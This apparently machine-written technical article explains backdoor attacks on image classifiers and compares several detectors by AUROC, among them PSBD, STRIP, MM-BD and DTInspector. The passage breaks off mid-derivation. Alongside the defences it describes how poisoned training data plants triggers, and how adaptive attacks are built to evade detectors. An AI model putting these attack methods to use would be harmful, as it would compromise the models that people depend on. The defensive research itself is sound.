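# Detecting backdoored classifiers from model uncertainty or sub-model similarity, and comparing the detectors by AUROC

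## Backdoored classifiers and the three things a detector can flag

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier works normally unless a picture contains a hidden pattern, called the trigger, in which case it returns a label that an attacker chose in advance. Backdoor detection is the attempt to find such classifiers, or the data that produces them, without knowing what the trigger looks like. Most detectors give each item they check a suspicion score. Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random bad item scores as more suspicious than a random clean one.

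Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a network that recognised US traffic signs about as well as a network without a backdoor. But when a stop sign carried a sticker roughly the size of a Post-it note, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. They then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photographed sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

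The victim of a backdoor attack has usually relied on others for part of the work, by paying for training, downloading a trained network or collecting training images from strangers. Checking the network's accuracy on held-out images does not reveal the backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger.

Let f be the classifier, B the operation that adds the trigger, and t the attacker's label. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor by two conditions on an ordinary picture x with correct label y: f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = t. Real networks meet both conditions for most pictures but not all, so experimenters report how often each one holds.

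### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training program or by editing the weights of a finished network, even by flipping bits in a running computer's memory. Poisoning the training data requires less of the attacker, who only has to add altered examples to the training set. The victim then creates the backdoor by training on them.

For a patch trigger, the alteration is

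x' = x(1 − m) + p·m

where x is the original picture, p holds the patch, and m is a mask of the same size as the picture. The formula applies pixel by pixel. Where m is 1, the patch replaces the original pixel; where m is 0, the original stays.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of ten classes. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) poison 10% of the training images, or 5,000. In their BadNets experiment, they put a 3×3 checkerboard, covering 9 of the 1,024 pixels, in the bottom right corner of each poisoned image and change its label to class 0, "airplane". If all 5,000 come from the other nine classes, the airplane class then holds 10,000 images, half of which show frogs, trucks and so on with a checkerboard in the corner. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers fit the labels. The checkerboard is the one thing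 the mislabelled images share, so the easiest way to fit them is to connect the checkerboard with "airplane".

Gu and colleagues describe the attacker's ideal as two networks side by side, one that classifies and one that recognises the trigger. Their experiments show that poisoned training can make a single network of ordinary design do both, so the backdoored classifier contains no separate piece of malicious code.

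A 10% poisoning rate is high. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition system with a dataset of about 600,000 images, and the attack worked more than 90% of the time with only around 50 poisoned images.

### Target class, success rate and poisoning rate

The target class is the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to that class, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it labels correctly. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the success rate as

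ASR = Pr[ f(B(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition y ≠ t excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. One in ten CIFAR-10 test images is already an airplane, so without the condition a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) uses looser wording, the proportion of attacked samples that the model assigns to the target label, so comparing low success rates requires knowing which version each paper computed.

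An attacker wants a backdoor with high ASR and unchanged clean accuracy, but some backdoored models in the published comparisons lose clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset described below, Li and colleagues' network without a backdoor reaches a clean accuracy of 0.615, while two of their backdoored networks reach only 0.470 and 0.455. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could have rejected those two without running a detector.

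The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, but papers usually exclude images that carry a trigger and keep their correct labels, and report these separately as a "cover rate". One of Li and colleagues' attacks has a 10% poisoning rate and two cover images for every poisoned one, so the attacker has altered about 30% of the data. According to *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), an attack's success depends on the fraction of poisoned samples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model.

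### The attacks in the usual comparisons

BadNets (Gu et al.) pastes a small patch onto an image and changes its label. Blend (Chen et al.) lays a faint second picture, often a Hello Kitty cartoon, over the whole image. The patch formula also covers Blend, with m set to a small constant, such as 0.2, at every pixel. TrojanNN also changes the labels, but a program generates its trigger.

Wrong labels make a backdoor attack easier to detect, since anyone who looks at a frog labeled "airplane" can see the error. Turner and colleagues hid 100 such images among 50,000, then used a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images to pick out the 300 images whose labels fit worst, which included about 20 of the 100. To avoid wrong labels, their label-consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class. It distorts them slightly, so that they still look right to a person but are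 hard for a network to classify, which makes the trigger an easier cue to learn.

Other attacks hide the trigger itself. *WaNet* (2021) warps each picture slightly with a fixed warping field, and adds training images with different warps and correct labels so that only the right warp sets off the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time, and the model had 94.15% accuracy on clean images. ISSBA, introduced in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), uses an encoder network to hide a string of text in each picture. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes the trigger as invisible noise that varies from one image to the next, so there is no common patch to find.

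Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced the Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Both are designed to evade detectors that rely on poisoned images forming a separate cluster inside the network. They leave correct labels on some of the triggered training images and use weaker triggers during training than at attack time. The trigger is a blended picture in Adaptive-Blend and patches in Adaptive-Patch.

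These attacks are normally "all-to-one", meaning the trigger makes the network assign any image to a single target class. In an "all-to-all" attack, the target depends on the image's true class. Gu and colleagues built one for handwritten digits in which the trigger makes the network classify each digit i as i + 1, and it failed on only 0.56% of triggered images. The difference matters for detection because the network must still recognise the digit in an all-to-all attack, whereas the trigger alone determines the answer in an all-to-one attack.

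### Three datasets

Most of the comparisons use the same three image datasets, including GTSRB (the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The sizes are those Li and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | 32×32 | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 |
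| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The number of classes changes what a poisoning rate means. At 10%, CIFAR-10 has one poisoned image for each genuine image of the target class. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 genuine images per class, so the same rate gives 10,000 poisoned images, or 20 for each genuine one. A defender who counted the labels would notice. A label-consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, and these make up just 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet's training set. Li and colleagues also list a 10% rate for that attack on Tiny ImageNet, which is possible only if the attacker adds images or the percentage refers to something else.

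### Training samples, inputs and whole models

A detector can judge three kinds of thing, and the defender's position differs in each case.

Training-sample detection looks for poisoned examples in a training set. The defender has the whole suspect dataset and can train any network on it. In Li and colleagues' version, the defender also has unlabeled clean images, equal in number to 5% of the training set, but does not know the trigger, the target class, or how many examples are poisoned, if any. The defender scores each training image, removes the most suspicious ones, and retrains.

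Input-level detection looks for triggered images as they reach a deployed model. The defender may not have the training set, and may have either the model's weights or only query access, often with a few clean images for calibration. The detector scores each incoming image, and the defender can refuse to act on the suspicious ones.

Model-level detection gives one score to a whole network. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), a practitioner inspects a model from a public hub or an outside contractor before adopting it. Assumptions about access vary widely. Yu and colleagues read the weights of the last layer and use no images. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, use only queries, which return the model's confidence in each class, and a clean set of 1% to 10% of the test data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training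 Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use the weights and ten clean images per class. They explain that the training data is often missing because a company may buy a model without rights to its data, or the system may be so old that nobody can find the data.

An AUROC of 0.9 means something different in each of these three settings. For an input-level detector, it measures how well suspicion scores separate triggered pictures from clean ones, given that the model has a backdoor. Huang and colleagues ran two input-level detectors, TeCo and SCALE-UP, on a model with a BadNets backdoor and got AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.79. On a clean model the AUROCs were 0.45 and 0.51, which is close to chance, as expected, since the trigger is just a patch to a clean model. But the detectors still produce scores on a clean model, and a defender who acts on them will reject legitimate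 pictures. Huang and colleagues conclude that the defender should test the model first and screen inputs only if the model fails and has to stay in use.

The AUROCs also rest on different amounts of evidence. In the CIFAR-10 example, a training-sample AUROC compares 5,000 poisoned images with 45,000 clean ones, all judged using one trained network. Huang and colleagues' model-level AUROC compares 30 backdoored models with 30 clean ones. Their results table lists it beside the AUROCs of Spectral Signature and Activation Clustering, two methods designed to clean training sets. The higher AUROC in such a table does not identify the better detector, because the detectors are designed for different tasks.

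### Why uncertainty and similarity might work

A defender who does not know the trigger has to assume something about it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every existing defence makes such an assumption, explicitly or implicitly. Researchers have proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

Detectors based on uncertainty rely on the trigger being an easy shortcut, and Turner and colleagues' experiments support this assumption. When they put a trigger on correctly labelled, undistorted images, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% ASR, because the network could already recognise those images without the trigger. The attack worked once the images were harder to classify. If a patch alone is enough to determine the prediction, switching off part of the network should seldom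 change it. The prediction for an ordinary image rests on many weaker features, so it should change more often. The model should therefore be unusually certain about triggered images, so the detection score has to rise as uncertainty falls.

Attackers can break this assumption. Qi and colleagues keep the correct labels on some triggered training images so that the trigger alone no longer determines the prediction and the network must also use the rest of the image. All-to-all attacks have a similar effect, though they aren't designed for it.

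Similarity-based detectors instead assume that a model that has learned an extra task will differ from one that has not. Qi and colleagues describe the backdoored network as having learned two tasks with little connection between them. Gu and colleagues found signs of the second task in their traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present. If the two tasks use different parts of the network, then removing or rescaling some parts should affect triggered and clean pictures differently, and altered copies of the network should disagree in ways that help reveal the backdoor. A defender can also train reference models and compare the suspect with them. But networks without backdoors also differ from one another, at least partly because training starts from random weights. The defender needs to estimate how large that ordinary difference is,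 which requires clean data, extra training or both.

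## Scoring images by prediction uncertainty under dropout

PSBD (Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection) scores every image in a suspect training set by how much the network's prediction for it changes under dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero. Li and colleagues first tried a standard measure of uncertainty, but it failed on two of their seven attacks, so they designed a new score.

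### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. This discourages overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the network does worse on new ones. After training, the network normally runs with every unit on. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left dropout on and ran each input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random selection of units, which in effect makes it a different sub-model. This procedure, called Monte Carlo dropout, takes the average of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as the measure of uncertainty.

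A network's own confidence in a class can mislead. For an input far from the training data, a network may give one class a probability of almost 1, even though other networks that fit the training data equally well would disagree. Gal and Ghahramani could treat the variance as uncertainty because they proved that training with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which weighs many possible networks instead of settling on one. Their proof does not cover PSBD, which trains its network without dropout and inserts it afterwards. PSBD is better thought of as a stress test, and only experiments can show whether it works.

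In their pilot study, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. They compared the average uncertainty of poisoned training images, clean training images and 2,500 clean images from outside the training set. They measured each image's uncertainty as the standard deviation, across passes, of the confidence in its most likely class. They expected the poisoned images to have the lowest uncertainty and the unseen images to have the highest.

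With BadNets and most other attacks, the poisoned images had clearly lower uncertainty than the clean ones. With WaNet, their uncertainty sometimes matched or exceeded that of the clean images, and with Adaptive-Blend at 1% poisoning, it was slightly higher than that of the clean training images. The team then tripled the pixel values before the dropout passes, hoping to disrupt ordinary image features more than the trigger. For WaNet, this made the gap between poisoned and clean images smaller.

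The standard deviation can miss a change of class because it compares the dropout passes only with each other, not with the prediction made without dropout. Suppose the network without dropout classifies a clean picture of a frog as "frog", and three dropout passes all change the answer to "airplane", with confidences of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. A poisoned picture of a frog is classified as "airplane" without dropout and stays "airplane" in three dropout passes, with confidences of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. The standard deviation is about 0.01 for both pictures, even though only the clean one changed class. This measure also depends heavily on the dropout rate, and Li and colleagues saw no good way to choose that rate without knowing the attack.

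### Prediction shift and the PSU score

The remedy is to compare the damaged network with the undamaged one. A prediction shift occurs when switching dropout on changes the predicted class. For a set of images D and k dropout passes per image, the shift ratio is the share of passes in which this happens:

σ(D) = (1 / k|D|) · Σₓ Σᵢ 1[ ŷᵢ(x) ≠ ŷ(x) ]

Here ŷ(x) is the class predicted without dropout, ŷᵢ(x) is the class predicted on dropout pass i, and the bracket is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. If 1,000 images get three passes each and the predicted class changes in 2,400 of the 3,000 passes, the shift ratio is 0.8.

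Li and colleagues used three passes and plotted the shift ratio against the dropout rate p. (Their formula defines p as the chance of keeping a unit, but shifts become more common as p rises, so p must actually be the chance of switching one off.) In a network without a backdoor, triggered and clean images followed similar curves. In the BadNets and WaNet networks, the curves separated. At a dropout rate of about 0.7, the shift ratio was around 0.8 for clean images and close to 0 for poisoned ones. Almost all the clean images that shifted moved to the target class.

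The shift ratio describes a set of images. For a single image, three yes-or-no results make a coarse score, so the team measured the fall in confidence instead. Let c be the class the network predicts without dropout, and P_c its confidence in that class. Prediction Shift Uncertainty is

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) · Σᵢ P_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x)

where P_c⁽ⁱ⁾ is the confidence in the same class c on dropout pass i.

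Suppose the classifier's confidence in "frog" for the clean image is 0.98 without dropout and averages 0.10 with it, giving a PSU of 0.88. If its confidence for the poisoned frog goes from 0.99 to a mean of 0.97, the PSU is 0.02. A low PSU is therefore suspicious. Negating PSU makes higher scores more suspicious, as elsewhere in this text, so the poisoned image scores −0.02 and the clean one −0.88. Without the sign flip, the computed AUROC would be one minus the correct value.

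PSU also measures a drop in confidence when the predicted class stays the same. For example, an image whose confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.55 has a PSU of 0.43. But PSU can't exceed the starting confidence, so a blurry clean image that starts at 0.30 may look suspicious just because the network's confidence was low from the start.

### The procedure

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, including whatever poison it contains. Use data augmentation (random variations of the training images) only if the network generalises poorly without it. Li and colleagues used it for all of Tiny ImageNet, and for Adaptive-Blend on the other two datasets.
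2. Choose the dropout rate. Compute the shift ratio of the clean validation images and of the training set at a range of rates. Look for a rate where the validation ratio is close to 0.8 and exceeds the training ratio by as much as possible.
3. Take a network from late in training and compute the PSU of every training image and every validation image.
4. Flag each training image whose PSU is below the 25th percentile of the validation scores.

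The second step works because poisoned images rarely shift, so they lower the training set's ratio. If clean images shift 80% of the time and poisoned ones never do, 10% poisoning lowers the ratio from 0.80 to 0.72. With 1% poisoning it falls only to 0.792, and a difference that small could easily have another cause, such as the network having been trained on the clean images in that set.

The fourth step flags a quarter of the validation images by construction. It flags a smaller share of the clean training images, between 4% and 22% in the main experiments, likely because the network is more confident about images it trained on, so its confidence in them can drop further. The procedure doesn't test whether the dataset is poisoned, so it would remove images from a clean dataset too.

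### The "neuron bias" explanation

Li and colleagues attribute prediction shift to what they call neuron bias. They suggest that during training, some paths through the network become predisposed towards a particular class. When every unit is on, an ordinary image supplies enough evidence to outweigh this bias. Dropout removes much of that evidence, so the bias determines the prediction. In a backdoored network, the trigger makes the bias towards the target class especially strong, so dropout shifts predictions for clean images towards that class, which the network already predicts for poisoned images.

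To check this, they plotted 64 of the 512 feature maps from the BadNets network's last convolutional layer for a clean image and its triggered copy. A feature map is a grid showing where in the image one learned feature is active. Without dropout, the maps for the two images had little in common. With dropout, they looked almost identical. A similar plot for WaNet showed the same trend.

This fits the explanation, since a network must give the same answer for two images with the same final features. But the comparison uses very few images and relies largely on visual inspection. The team counted activations as matching if they were non-zero and differed by no more than 1, which is informative only if typical activations are much larger than 1. The maps also do not show why the remaining features should favour the target class.

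In the CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor, about 60% of the clean images that shifted moved to a single class, so this kind of bias does not require a trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean images tended to move to a few classes other than the target. Li and colleagues suspect that the network generalised too poorly there to form a stable bias towards the target. PSBD still separated clean from poisoned images, so it only requires the clean images to lose more confidence than the poisoned ones, whichever class they move to.

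### Results on three datasets

The table gives PSBD's TPR and FPR for each attack. The poisoning rate is 10% for all attacks except Adaptive-Blend, which has a rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 2% on Tiny ImageNet. The last two columns compare PSBD's AUROCs on Tiny ImageNet with those of CD-L, a detector that looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce the network's answer.

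| Attack | CIFAR-10 TPR/FPR | GTSRB TPR/FPR | Tiny ImageNet TPR/FPR | Tiny ImageNet AUROC, PSBD | Tiny ImageNet AUROC, CD-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000/0.104 | 0.987/0.202 | 0.989/0.088 | 0.993 | 0.474 |
| Blend | 1.000/0.135 | 0.910/0.207 | 0.919/0.108 | 0.958 | 0.922 |
| TrojanNN | 0.983/0.171 | 0.952/0.212 | 0.961/0.222 | 0.963 | 0.877 |
| Label-consistent | 0.992/0.130 | 0.944/0.203 | 0.839/0.039 | 0.996 | 0.548 |
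| WaNet | 1.000/0.116 | 0.996/0.115 | 0.959/0.086 | 0.985 | 0.831 |
| ISSBA | 1.000/0.113 | 0.999/0.211 | 0.886/0.209 | 0.907 | 0.801 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.982/0.184 | 0.899/0.194 | 0.949/0.095 | 0.969 | 0.705 |
| Average | 0.994/0.136 | 0.955/0.192 | 0.929/0.121 | 0.967 | 0.737 |

PSBD catches more than 80% of the poisoned images in every row, including WaNet and Adaptive-Blend, where Monte Carlo dropout failed. Where the poisoning rate was 10%, lowering it to 5% changed the averages little, to 0.973/0.152 on CIFAR-10, 0.937/0.189 on GTSRB and 0.939/0.126 on Tiny ImageNet. PSBD also remained effective against two attacks that Li and colleagues designed to defeat it.

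The label-consistent attack on Tiny ImageNet has the highest AUROC in the table and the lowest TPR. A detector can rank images almost perfectly and still miss many poisoned ones if its threshold is too strict, but these figures cannot come from a single set of scores. If a threshold flags 3.9% of the clean images and misses 16.1% of the poisoned ones, every flagged clean image ranks above every missed poisoned one. At least 0.039 × 0.161, or 0.6%, of the pairs of one clean and one poisoned image are then in the wrong order, which limits the AUROC to about 0.994, below the reported 0.996. The mismatch may arise because Li and colleagues averaged their results over ten trials, or the AUROC may come from different runs.

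### What the false positives cost

In the BadNets experiment on CIFAR-10, PSBD discards all 5,000 poisoned images (TPR 1.000) but also 0.104 × 45,000 = 4,680 clean ones (FPR 0.104), so nearly half of the images it discards are clean. The ratio is much worse when fewer images are poisoned. For Adaptive-Blend, PSBD discards 491 of 500 poisoned images and about 9,100 clean ones, more than 18 for each poisoned image.

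Other detectors can flag fewer clean images by mistake. SCAn, which separates each image's internal features into a part shared by its class and a part that varies from image to image, also caught all 5,000 BadNets images in Li and colleagues' comparison, while wrongly flagging about 400 clean ones. But it caught none of the Adaptive-Blend images.

PSBD may also remove more clean images from some classes than from others. If dropout pushes every prediction towards "airplane", predictions for genuine airplanes would not shift, so PSBD should find them suspicious. Removing most of them would leave the retrained classifier with few examples of that class. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues do not break the losses down by class, and airplanes cannot explain every false positive. In the label-consistent attack, a 10% poisoning rate poisons all 5,000 airplanes, so none of the clean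 images are airplanes, but PSBD still flagged 13% of them.

### A re-test with less poison and more attacks

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested PSBD against twelve attacks while evaluating their own detector. They used poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, and PSBD did much worse. On CIFAR-10, its average TPR was 74.1% and its average FPR was 19.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they were 54.8% and 2.5%, and on Tiny ImageNet they were 53.0% and 4.1%.

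The CIFAR-10 average combines high detection rates on most attacks with very low rates on three. PSBD caught at least 90% of the poisoned images in all eight attacks that change labels, and 95.8% in the label-consistent attack. In the other three attacks that keep correct labels, it caught 14.1%, 2.6% and 0.2%, while flagging between 19% and 26% of the clean images. At this threshold, it did worse on those three attacks than random flagging, which would flag poisoned and clean images at the same rate. This suggests that the score itself fails on these attacks and that a better threshold would probably not fix it.

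On Tiny ImageNet, PSBD caught only 4.3% of WaNet's images at 1% poisoning, compared with 95.9% at 10% in the original experiments. The lower poisoning rate is a plausible cause, since Li and colleagues suggest that fewer poisoned images create a weaker bias. A shortage of clean images is unlikely to explain the drop, because Yang and colleagues gave each method 30 per class, or 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, more than the 5,000 in the original study. On CIFAR-10, however, 30 per class is only 300 images, compared with 2,500 in the original study.

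The two teams must also have trained their networks differently, because a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached 95.0% accuracy in the re-test and 85.3% in the original study. PSBD may depend on the training method as well as on the attack, and these experiments do not separate the two effects.

### Disturbing the picture instead of the network

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, had already used the stability of triggered predictions to screen inputs at run time. STRIP leaves the network intact and blends each incoming picture with N randomly chosen clean pictures. The network classifies all N blends, and the detector measures how undecided the answers are with Shannon entropy. If the network gives blend n a probability of yⱼ for class j, the entropy of that blend is

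Hₙ = −Σⱼ yⱼ log₂ yⱼ

and the score for the incoming picture is the average over all N blends. A blend that the network splits evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. One to which it gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08. A clean picture becomes ambiguous when another picture covers it, whereas a strong trigger continues to produce the target class. Low entropy is therefore suspicious, and the sign has to be flipped here as well.

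The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean inputs and set the threshold at the percentile that matches the false positive rate (FPR) the defender will accept. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold for a 1% FPR was 0.28. At that threshold, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images. For handwritten digits with a nine-pixel square as the trigger, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered inputs at a 1% FPR and 0.75% at a 3% FPR. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took under 5.

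STRIP depends on the trigger working on almost any picture. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger worked 98.2% of the time on pictures from seven classes but less than 20% of the time on ships and trucks. Clean and triggered inputs still had different entropy distributions. But a defender with no triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold, and the team concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such attacks.

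When Li and colleagues applied STRIP to CIFAR-10 training images, it detected more than 99% of the images poisoned by BadNets, Blend, TrojanNN and the label-consistent attack, but only 5.0% of those poisoned by WaNet and 1.4% of those poisoned by Adaptive-Blend. Li and colleagues attribute the two low rates to the triggered training images that WaNet and Adaptive-Blend leave correctly labelled.

A recent relative of STRIP adds random noise instead of other pictures. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compare the network's class probabilities for an image with those for J noisy copies:

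RPP(x) = (1/J) · Σⱼ maxᵧ | pᵧ(x) − pᵧ(x + εⱼ) |

where pᵧ is the probability of class y and εⱼ is the noise in copy j. Small values are suspicious, as with PSU. The main difference in the formula is that PSU follows only the class that the network originally predicted, while RPP takes the largest change in any class.

Lin and colleagues designed this score for datasets in which some classes are much larger than others. On handwritten digits with a BadNets trigger, the detector SCALE-UP had an FPR of 17.5% when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 84.3% when it was 100 times the size. They attribute this increase to detectors' reliance on statistics of the whole dataset, including thresholds that apply to every class. PSBD's 25th percentile is one such threshold.

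### Earlier tests of network uncertainty

Before PSBD, researchers disagreed about whether poisoned inputs make a model more or less uncertain. In *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) expected more uncertainty on poisoned inputs than on clean ones. They trained Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and drew 40 sets of weights for each input. Their score was the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when the sampled networks are each confident but disagree.

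With 10% of the training images poisoned, the AUROC was 0.832 on handwritten digits and 0.586 on CIFAR-10. Both fell almost to chance at 50% poisoning, which Subedar and colleagues attribute to the network learning the poisoned images as part of its normal data. Treating low uncertainty as suspicious, instead of high, would have turned the 0.832 into 0.168. Poisoned images may have produced higher uncertainty because the attack was all-to-all, so the trigger alone did not determine the predicted class.

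Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, used a test similar to prediction shift four years before PSBD. They applied dropout to the fully connected layers of backdoored networks, at rates between 0.5 and 0.8, and treated an input as suspicious if its predicted class did not change. This worked on an eight-layer traffic-sign network and on two face-recognition versions of VGG-16, a much larger network.

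The method failed on a four-layer network for handwritten digits, where triggered inputs changed class about as readily as clean ones. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor occupying only a few neurons in such a simple network, so that dropout destroys it along with everything else, while enough of it survives in a large network. This is plausible, but the failure was observed in only one network, and the dataset and trigger changed along with the architecture.

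## Scoring a whole model by its confidence

PSBD and STRIP need triggered images, either from a poisoned training set or from an attacker's inputs. A company that has just downloaded a network has neither, so it has to look for signs of a backdoor in the network itself.

Most detectors for this situation compute a score for each class that measures how strongly the network can favour that class. The scores should be similar in a clean network, but an all-to-one backdoor should make the target class stand out, because it has a shortcut that no other class has. If nine classes score between 4 and 6 and the tenth scores 15, the tenth is probably the attacker's target, and the size of the gap is the detection score for the whole model.

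### Why one class should be unusually confident

An attacker who alters only a few training images needs the network to learn a lot from each one. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the network therefore becomes very confident about poisoned images. They prove an upper limit on how much poisoning can raise the network's average loss, which they treat as a stand-in for the attack's success. The limit is low when there are few poisoned images and the network fits them about as well as a clean network fits the originals. But the limit depends on the size of the difference in fit, not its direction, so the proof does not show that the network must be more confident about the poisoned images.

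In an experiment with a BadNets attack that had an attack success rate of 85%, the network's average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned training images and 0.92 on clean images of the target class.

A gap of 0.03 is too small to identify a class reliably, so their detector, DTInspector, amplifies it. For each class, it takes the 50 training images that the network is most confident about and the 50 it is least confident about. It searches for a small patch that makes the network give the confident images some other label, then puts the same patch on the unconfident ones. The class's transfer ratio is the share of unconfident images whose label changes.

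In a clean class, a patch that disrupts the confident images usually disrupts the unconfident ones too. In the target class, most of the confident images are poisoned, and the easiest way to change their label is to cover the trigger. Such a patch has little effect on images without a trigger, so the transfer ratio is unusually low. DTInspector was correct in 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset. It failed on a reflection trigger in photographs of faces, where the trigger covered the middle of the face and a patch there could change the network's prediction for almost any picture.

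### The largest possible margin

Unlike DTInspector, which needs the training data, MM-BD (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) needs no images. It works with logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Large differences in logits can become tiny differences in probability when the probabilities are close to 1. With two classes, a lead of 10 in the logits gives a probability of 0.99995, and a lead of 20 gives 0.999999998.

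For class c with logit g_c, the maximum margin is the largest lead that any image can give it over its nearest rival:

r_c = maxₓ [ g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x) ]

The image x need not look like anything. MM-BD finds it as follows:

1. Start with random pixels and adjust them step by step to increase the margin of class c, keeping every pixel within the valid range.
2. Repeat from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin.
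3. Do the same for every class, set aside the class with the largest margin, and fit a gamma distribution to the margins of the others.
4. Compute how surprising the largest margin would be if it came from that distribution.

With K classes and a largest margin of r_max, the last step gives a p-value:

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

where H(r) is the fitted probability of a margin below r. The power allows for the fact that the largest of many values is always somewhat extreme. Suppose a ten-class network has H(r_max) = 0.99. Then p = 1 − 0.99⁹ = 0.086, and the network passes at the usual threshold of 0.05. If H(r_max) is 0.999, p is 0.009 and MM-BD flags the network. Since a low p is suspicious, 1 − p can serve as the detection score.

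Genuine birds vary in species, pose and lighting, while the trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image. Wang and colleagues argue that this repetition makes the network overfit to the trigger, and that the overfitting produces a large margin by raising the target's logit and lowering all the others.

They also give a short proof for a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, g_c(x) = w_c·x. Suppose training gives every image a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x from class s, that means

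w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

and for the same image with the trigger v added and the label changed to t,

w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger has to offset the evidence for the true class s and then put class t ahead by at least τ, so the trigger alone gives t a lead of at least 2τ over s. This compares only minimum margins and does not limit how large a clean class's margin can be.

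Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on 30 clean networks per dataset and 30 backdoored ones per attack, except on Tiny ImageNet, where they used ten of each. They counted a detection only if it also identified the correct target class.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks caught (range over attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13.3% | 76.7–100% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 10.0% | 73.3–100% |
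| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% | 90–100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0% | 90% |

A threshold of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean networks, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged more than 10%, because nine margins are too few to fit a distribution accurately. All-to-all attacks are a harder problem because every class is a target. That leaves no ordinary classes to compare with, so MM-BD needs a threshold from outside the network.

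MM-BD did much worse in later tests by another group. On 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks, it detected 35.1% of the backdoored ones and flagged 19.4% of the clean ones, even though the testers had re-tuned its threshold. Harder attacks and unfamiliar architectures explain only part of the gap. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and patch triggers, it detected 8 of 32 networks, while Wang and colleagues had detected all 30 in their multi-source BadNets test with the same dataset and architecture. The patches differed, and the training settings probably did too. MM-BD's signal may depend on how strongly a network has overfitted, which varies with the training.

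### What poisoning does to the last layer

The testers were developing their own detectors, which avoid MM-BD's slow search by looking only at the end of the network. In most image classifiers, the earlier layers turn a picture x into a list of features f(x), and the last layer computes one logit per class:

z_i = w_i·f(x) + b_i

Here w_i is the list of weights for class i, and b_i is its bias, a constant the network adds for every picture. DFBScanner, by Yu and colleagues, reads only these weights and biases, without running the network.

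The reason for looking there comes from the training rule. Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for a picture labelled t is L = −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the network gives to t. For a poisoned picture x̂, the gradients are

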